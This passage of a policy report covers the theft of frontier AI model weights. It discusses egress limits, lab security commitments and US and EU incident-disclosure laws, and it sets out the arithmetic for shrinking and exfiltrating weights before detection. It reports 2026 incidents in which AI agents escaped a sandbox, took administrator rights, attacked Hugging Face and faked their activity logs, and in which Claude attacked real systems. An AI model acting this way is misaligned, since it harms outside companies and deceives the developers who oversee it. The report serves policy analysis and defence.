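The thief may not need to send the whole terabyte. Labs commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but a model still works fairly well with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which makes the copy a quarter of the size. A thief who can run code on the machines that hold the weights can round them before sending anything.

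| Egress limit | Full copy (1 terabyte) | 4-bit copy (250 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The limit helps only if the lab detects the thief and cuts off access before the copy is complete. A limit of 1 megabit per second would prevent a complete copy if the lab detected the intruder after 14 days, Mandiant's median for all intrusions, but not after 122 days, the median for espionage. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder could have sent out the smaller copy almost four times in the nine days that OpenAI took to detect its agents' administrator rights in June.

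A lab can also start from its detection time and work out the limit. To keep a 250-gigabyte copy from leaving within 122 days, B has to be below about 190,000 bits per second. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's full size, since part of a model may be useful and people may find better ways to shrink it. That lowers the limit to about 76,000 bits per second, not much faster than a telephone modem of the 1990s. Half of the espionage cases lasted longer than the 122-day median, and preventing theft over those longer periods would require an even lower limit.

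RAND's example for SL4 is stricter still. All connections together may carry no more than 5% of the size of the weights in a year, so sending out even a tenth of the model would take two years. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is about 1,600 bytes per second. A token, a short piece of text, takes up roughly four bytes, so each protected copy could send out only about 400 tokens per second. A lab with millions of customers would have to loosen the limit or run many protected copies, even though the aim is to keep few.

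This helps explain why egress limits caused one of the most heated arguments among RAND's experts. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use. Either view can be right, depending on which copy of the weights the limit protects. A limit that would cripple a public chatbot may hardly affect a store of finished models that researchers seldom open.

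The limit also has to count everyone's traffic together. As an example for SL3, RAND gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and allows 50 accounts. A thief with all 50 accounts could take 50 gigabytes a month and would have the 4-bit copy in five months. For the same kind of access, RAND also suggests a total limit of 1% of the model. For a one-terabyte model that is 10 gigabytes, while the 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes in a year, 60 times as much.

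Delaying an attacker helps only if something alerts the lab in the meantime. At SL3, a lab can place a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to access. Many experts doubt that such decoys work, and they may be right about patient spies, but hrbrmstr's decoy credentials did detect an automated theft.

### What the labs promise

Most large labs have published a policy that ties a model's protection to what it can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. If a lab's tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, for instance, the lab promises stronger security. Several companies have rewritten their own policies since the start of 2025.

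Google DeepMind is the most specific about attackers. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum security level for each dangerous capability, to apply across the whole field. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, raises the security level for models that people could misuse. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. RAND puts those attackers at SL3, so Google has adopted much of SL3's aim, though it has not promised all of SL3's controls.

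Anthropic has both weakened and strengthened its security promises. Its ASL-3 protections are intended to stop criminal groups and similar attackers. In May 2025, shortly before first applying them, Anthropic narrowed them to exclude sophisticated insiders. It published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, security must now cover insider threats, and Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Ding's theft at Google shows why protection against insiders matters, since he had valid access throughout.

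The same revision removed a stronger guarantee, Anthropic's promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some commitments sensible only if its competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for what the industry should do together, which is a much weaker promise to meet that level alone.

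OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires security controls for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified its response to the next level, "Critical", and asks it to name the attackers it means to stop. A promise of strong security is hard to test without knowing whether it covers only amateur hackers or also foreign intelligence services.

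In August 2026 OpenAI found that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking. It required its strictest security safeguards for Astra and for cybersecurity work, and paused many of those jobs until it had moved them to safer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework. The new safeguards probably improved security more than the paragraph missing from the framework would have, but they came after agents had taken over parts of the research systems.

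Meta published the second version of its policy in April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls it more rigorous than the first. In the first version, from February 2025, Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers both state and non-state actors who might use a model to cause a catastrophe. Meta could plan for a state's misuse of a model without being able to stop that state from stealing it.

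xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That leaves out states.

| Lab and policy | Attackers covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criminal groups and insiders | SL4 is a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | None named in the 2025 version | No response specified in 2025 for "Critical" models |
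| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | "Security Level 2+" does not extend to states |
| Meta, April 2026 | State and non-state actors, as people who might cause harm | Covering them as misusers is no promise to stop them as thieves |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | States |

The labs mostly check these promises themselves. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to the newsletter analysis, Google DeepMind's framework also relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic plans to publish a report on its risks every three to six months and says it will work towards having outsiders review these reports. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has sections on choosing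 those reviewers and giving them access.

Outside auditors examine some ordinary security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on security. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the measures include encrypted weights and approval by several people, and OpenAI aligns its controls with ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, two common schemes for security audits. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows its stated procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that those procedures would stop a skilled thief. To test that, a lab needs to hire people to try to steal the weights.

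The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares the labs from outside. Anthropic received the highest grade, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index covers safety practices in general, so a lab could score well and still have weights that are easy to steal.

### Whether labs should aim for SL4 and SL5

None of these promises would reassure someone worried mainly about attacks by states, and there are good reasons for that worry. RAND cites 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, and a remark by an FBI director that implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. States also have a cost advantage. A flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, which would deter many criminals, but an intelligence service that already knows of one can use it against another target for very little.

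AI may also give weaker attackers some of the same abilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, gives this as one reason for a national effort to reach the top level. A lab that has already promised to stop criminals will also have to do more each year if AI makes them better at finding software flaws. If the lab leaves its policy and defences unchanged, it could gradually stop keeping its promise.

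Supporters of SL5 want to start early because a lab cannot quickly move a data centre, redesign its chips or build a team with experience of fighting intelligence agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 people from labs, chip suppliers, data centres and national security are developing a plan and a standard. Thiergart (2025), who leads the project with Phil Reiner, said in *Security* that it aims to make SL5 an option for US labs within three years, or by about May 2028. This aim is more modest than requiring SL5. It leaves that decision for later but funds the slow work now.

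The main objection is that these levels would greatly slow research. At SL4, a lab lets only carefully reviewed programs run on machines with access to the weights. RAND expects popular AI software to fail the review because it depends on so much other code, so the lab would have to secure that software at great effort or write its own. It would also need about 100 security staff, with the power to overrule product teams and researchers. A lab that did all this alone might lose its lead to a competitor that did not, which is why Anthropic wants other labs to adopt these protections too. The argument is serious, but any lab can make it, and if they all do, none will adopt the protections.

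The effort might also fail. RAND wrote in 2024 that products then on sale could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. A company can check job applicants, for example, but it has no intelligence service to tell it that one of them works for a foreign government. Some of the experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states, while others thought that SL3 was enough to stop every attacker. Given this disagreement, a lab's claim to have reached SL4 should carry little weight unless outsiders have rigorously tested its security.

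Stronger defences could still be worthwhile even if a top-priority operation would always succeed. By RAND's definition, even the most capable states run only a handful of such operations, so a lab that resists their more routine attacks forces them to choose whether to use one on it. If a theft takes two years instead of two weeks, the model will also be older by the time the attacker has it.

The order in which a lab adds protections may matter more than the final level it reaches. RAND recommends that labs complete one level before spending heavily on the next, except for measures that take years to prepare. The record of 2026 fits this advice, since a shared login and a weekend alert that went unanswered for hours are lower-level problems that a state could exploit as easily as anyone else. A data centre with one-way links would be a poor purchase for a lab that had not fixed these problems,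 but a lab choosing a building now should probably choose one where such links could be added later.

### What the public record shows

No one has publicly confirmed a case of an intruder breaking into a frontier lab and stealing the weights of its leading model. RAND does list one leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. A company cannot recall weights once they are public. The October 2026 breach at Fireworks exposed "incomplete" weights that belonged to its customers.

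In the latest US government warning, issued in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese AI companies were systematically using distillation against US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it can copy a model's abilities without any weights leaving the lab. A company that already had the weights would have less need to do this, so the warning is slight evidence that those companies do not have them. However, a spy agency might have stolen weights and kept them for itself.

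The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A lab that discovers a breach may keep it quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The lack of any public report of a theft is stronger evidence that none happened if the likely thief is a criminal gang than if it is an intelligence service. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone had stolen a frontier lab's weights. A criminal gang would probably have demanded money or published the file, so if the thief was a gang, there might have been an 80% chance that the public would have heard by now. Hearing nothing would then lower the 20% to about 5%. If the thief was an intelligence service, and only one such theft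 in ten became public, hearing nothing would lower the 20% to about 18%.

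## What has to be disclosed, to whom and how fast

A lab that discovers a theft of its model weights in December 2026 has five days to tell the European Commission, if it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It has to tell California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, only if the theft has caused a death or injury. Most other disclosure laws apply only if the thief took personal data or the victim sells shares to the public. A lab may not have to disclose a theft of research ideas or internal credentials under any of these laws.

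### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, under which a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury
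- a model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

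SB 53 covers stolen weights only when death or injury follows, with one possible exception. The law counts intangible property, which may include weights, so if a model stole weights worth more than $1 billion without human oversight, the theft might qualify as a catastrophe. The same theft by a human would not qualify unless the stolen model then caused a catastrophe.

This condition can delay a report until long after it would be useful. Suppose a lab discovers on 3 March that someone has copied its weights, and in September a criminal uses the copy in an attack that injures one person. The lab does not have to report the theft until the injury occurs. A report in March might have helped the police trace the copy.

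An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) notes that amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which also covers stolen weights if the theft results in damage to or loss of property. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not oblige the company to report anything.

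A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, but the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

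A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. That maximum is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they do not follow their published framework. A lab that lost its weights because it ignored its own security rules could therefore be fined if the state found out, even if it never had to report the theft. Large developers must also regularly send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A lab could describe misbehaving agents in these summaries, although the law requires it to summarize risk assessments, not list incidents.

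### New York and Illinois from January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version went further than California's law. Under that version, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, unauthorised access to a model's weights could count as a safety incident even if nobody was injured, as long as it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The earlier version also set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation.

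New York's governor signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who passed them in 2026. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires disclosure of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, as in California. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

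New York kept a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second condition, a company could postpone the deadline by postponing its conclusion. Neither condition helps when nobody has noticed the intrusion. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had administrator rights on the package server, and no reporting deadline could have begun before then.

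Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York opened a portal on 10 November, and that large developers must register there by the day the law takes effect. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2028.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that mostly takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law and again sets a 72-hour deadline. The audits, which begin in 2028, may matter more than the deadline, because an auditor with access to a lab's internal records might find incidents the lab missed or chose not to report.

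LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could report an intrusion on time and delete the relevant logs a month later under its normal schedule.

These laws also place the duty to report on the model's developer. Hugging Face had no duty to report the July intrusion under SB 53 unless it had trained a model above the threshold, and the same applies to Fireworks, Mercor or a contractor whose worker shares a login. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York also needs independent reporting for smaller models and agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. The developers of such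 models may fall below the threshold, and whoever releases such a worm is unlikely to report it.

### The EU's wider trigger

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and protect those models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, which would be $300 million for a lab with $10 billion in revenue.

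The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* lists death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not the theft of model weights.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code requires companies to report major cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of model weights, to the Commission and national authorities, even if nobody has died.

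The reporting deadline depends on the type of incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The deadline may be longer for a death than for a breach because it can take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a good reason to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. A lab that does not sign must still report serious incidents, but it could argue that a theft of weights is not one.

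The Code also addresses part of LaRoche's criticism of the state laws. Signatories must update their incident reports regularly and keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The theft of model weights is serious enough that it must be reported, but the theft of a research discussion or internal credentials might not be.

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team about severe security incidents that affect their products and about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The first warning about an exploited flaw is due within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. The law could apply to a lab whose signing key is stolen, since the thief could use the key to make a malicious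 app look genuine.

### Personal data and listed companies

Data-breach laws are older and much better known than the AI laws. California's law requires a company to notify residents if an intruder obtains certain unencrypted personal information about them, such as a name together with a driving licence number. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days to send the notices. They must also tell the attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected. This type of law is probably why Uber wrote to its drivers after the Fireworks breach.

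The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers any personal data, including a work email address. A company has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

Neither law requires notice just because a company's secrets were stolen. A company must give notice if an intruder copies a list of customers' licence numbers but not if the intruder copies a new training method, even though the method may be worth far more.

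A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, does cover business secrets. A listed company must publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. But the rule does not apply to unlisted labs, and a large company can lose a great deal before the loss becomes material. The rule took effect for large companies on 18 December 2023, eleven days before Google discovered Ding's main theft. The public heard about the theft from prosecutors in March 2024, so Google's listed parent company, Alphabet, presumably did not consider it material.

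| Rule | Main trigger | Deadline | Who is told | Maximum fine | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State emergency office, in confidence | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State AI office, in confidence | $1 million, then $3 million | No; from 1 January 2027 |
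| EU AI Act with the Code | Serious harm; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Commission and national authorities, not the public | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Regulator; also the people affected if the risk is high | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Yes |
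| California's data-breach law | Theft of certain personal data | 30 days | Residents affected; attorney general if there are more than 500 | Varies; residents can also sue | Yes |
| SEC rule | Cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material | The public | Varies | Yes, for listed companies |

### The rules applied to four cases

The next table applies these rules to four of the cases, treating the 2023 intrusion as if it happened today. "Unclear" means too little is publicly known to decide, or the rule is vague. The results under the New York and Illinois laws would be the same as under SB 53, because the laws have the same triggers.

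| Case | SB 53 | EU Code | Data-breach laws | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | No: no weights taken and nobody hurt | Unclear: research discussions taken, but no weights | Probably not in California; unclear under the GDPR, as staff messages may contain personal data | No: OpenAI was not listed |
| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | No | Unclear: credentials taken | Probably not: OpenAI found no access to user data | No |
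| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, according to the state; arguable because of the agents' deception | Probably yes, for OpenAI: its models carried out a cyberattack | Unclear, for Hugging Face: the agents had a key to staff messages | No: neither company was listed |
| Mythos access, April 2026 | No: people used the model but are not known to have reached its weights | Unclear: unauthorised use may not be a serious breach | Probably not: no personal data is known to have leaked | No: Anthropic was not listed |

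US law did not clearly require a report for any of the four incidents. If an intruder took the same material from OpenAI's staff forum today, the company could probably decide, as it did in 2023, to tell neither the FBI nor the public. The EU Code might change that, but only if regulators treated a theft of research discussions as a serious breach.

The TanStack attack came four months before the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began. If it happened now, OpenAI might have to send a warning within 24 hours, because the malware reached repositories that held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps.

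California has said that the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported, but that is open to question. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

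The exclusion applies only to a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym tested whether models could exploit software flaws. Mission Local also reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 gives no way to measure that, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

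A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the high threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make companies report every hack or security lapse. That is reasonable, because malicious packages and leaked tokens are so common that officials could receive hundreds of reports about minor incidents. But the threshold also excluded an attack by hundreds of agents on another company, which is close to the danger lawmakers had in mind.

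State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right, but SB 1047 would at least have required yearly outside audits like those Illinois has now adopted.

OpenAI was faster than any of these laws would have required. It matched the stolen credentials with Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the deadlines ran from the match, New York's would have been 23 July, the EU's 25 July and California's 4 August. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. But OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and now knew who was behind it, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had known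 about its 2023 breach.

### What labs do without being told to

Public incident reports are voluntary, so companies decide what to put in them. Examples include Hugging Face's account, which fills 23 printed pages, and Anthropic's brief statement about Mythos. No frontier lab appears to have promised to publish a report on an intrusion within a fixed number of days.

The labs have described their plans only in general terms. In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), OpenAI said it had formal plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. But in August 2026 it was still working out which model behaviours should trigger escalation. The thresholds it described may have applied to other kinds of incident, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about a lab's own summary of its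 procedures. The survey found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

Labs can also share information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. This exchange is well suited to sharing details such as the address of a server an intruder used or the name of a malicious package. The public cannot tell whether members shared such details during the incidents of 2026, and an exchange among large labs would not by itself alert a small company whose database an agent had entered.

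A government agency can combine reports from several victims and warn a wider group of companies without naming the source, which removes some of the embarrassment of reporting. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a voluntary guide for AI companies on sharing information about incidents with the agency and each other. The usefulness of CISA's warnings depends on companies contacting it early.

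### How soon to tell

Early disclosure is most useful to people who can still act on it. Suppose a thief holds credentials for 20 companies and uses one company's each day. A warning after three days would reach 17 companies before their credentials were used, while one after 15 days would reach only five. If the thief's software tries every key within seconds, as hrbrmstr observed with the decoys, even the first warning comes too late to prevent entry. Companies that receive it can still search for the intruder and revoke any other credentials the intruder has taken.

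The best evidence for this argument is that OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its test records. Matias and Zhang also note that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly found similar ones that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

Neither state law sets up a way to warn other labs or the customers whose keys a thief has taken, however fast a report arrives. California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's office may send them to other government bodies. A federal agency that received a report could issue a general alert, but that would add another step when hours can matter.

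A company can tell people what to check before it can tell them what happened. A common argument for delay is that early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI gave its security team too much credit in July, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of why Claude had attacked real systems. False reassurance can do harm, because customers may stop looking for damage. The reporting laws allow for uncertainty in early reports. Developers in California and New York can amend a report later, and act legal explains that under the EU Code a company records what it does not yet know.

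Publishing too soon can also help attackers. It can invite a second break-in, and it may prompt the first intruder to destroy evidence or copy files faster. This risk justifies waiting until the company has closed the route, which took about a day at Hugging Face and 14 hours for OpenAI's login system. It is a weaker reason to stay quiet afterwards. The company can still privately warn others affected, giving them the intruder's addresses but not the details of the flaw.

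Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer, because a company that describes its own failures gives regulators and opposing lawyers a starting point. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. By October both had received subpoenas about safety incidents, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun investigating the OpenAI hack. Another lab with an undisclosed incident might reasonably conclude that it was safer not to disclose it.

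A lab that conceals a breach risks having a former employee or journalist reveal it later, and would then have to explain both the breach and the concealment. That risk may not deter a lab that thinks discovery is unlikely. A legal duty to disclose that applied to every lab would help more, since no company would stand out for being open. Lawmakers could also limit the use of a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it. That protection should not cover the failure itself, or a lab could escape the consequences of poor security by reporting the breach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as basic design choices.

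These arguments mostly concern publication, and they give a lab little reason to wait more than a few days before telling the authorities or the companies whose credentials were stolen. A detailed public account can follow once investigators know what happened, and a delay of several weeks does less harm if those who need to act have already been warned.

### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began looking into these incidents without waiting for a new law. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. The agency confirmed to CBS News that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers.

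Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises the details, which come from a person familiar with the inquiry. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make top executives testify. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

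The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the request for marketing materials suggests it might compare what a lab told customers about its security with the lab's own records. A company that advertised strict controls while dozens of jobs shared one login could face a case even if no customer data leaked. A case over stolen research secrets would be harder to build, because the agency would have to show that consumers were harmed or misled.

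The inquiry could therefore uncover incidents that none of the reporting laws cover. But it examines past events, and the FTC does not have to publish the documents it collects. If the FTC settles with a company, it could require that company to report future incidents, as it has done in data-security cases, but the requirement would not apply to other labs.

### What Congress and California could change

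Federal legislation could override the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the draft. The next Congress begins on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

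If the draft became law as written, it could suspend some or all of SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. Courts might have to decide whether a duty to report incidents counts as regulating the development of models. General data-breach laws would probably survive, because they do not single out AI. Little would change at first for the four cases in the table, because the states did not clearly require a report in any of them. The draft would have a greater effect on amendments, because the states might have to wait three years to widen their reporting triggers.

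The states have already prepared for a federal reporting rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard instead. A lab would then not have to file several reports on the same incident. But if the federal standard used the same reporting triggers as the state laws, it would have the same gaps.

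California is under pressure to close those gaps itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the state needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. OpenAI also said in August that the state's law, SB 53, should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident may have changed its mind, but OpenAI had also already disclosed its own failures and would lose little if its competitors had to do the same.

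The simplest amendment would delete the condition that stolen weights must lead to death or injury. This would add few reports, since no theft of a frontier lab's leading weights has been publicly confirmed, and it would cover none of the four cases in the table. To cover more of them, lawmakers would need to require reports of unauthorised control of the systems that train or store frontier models, and of attacks by a lab's models on outsiders. The first requirement would cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server if that server gave access to such systems, and the second would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The theft from the staff forum would still be exempt unless the law also covered research secrets, and it is difficult to write a rule for those that does not include every leaked chat message.
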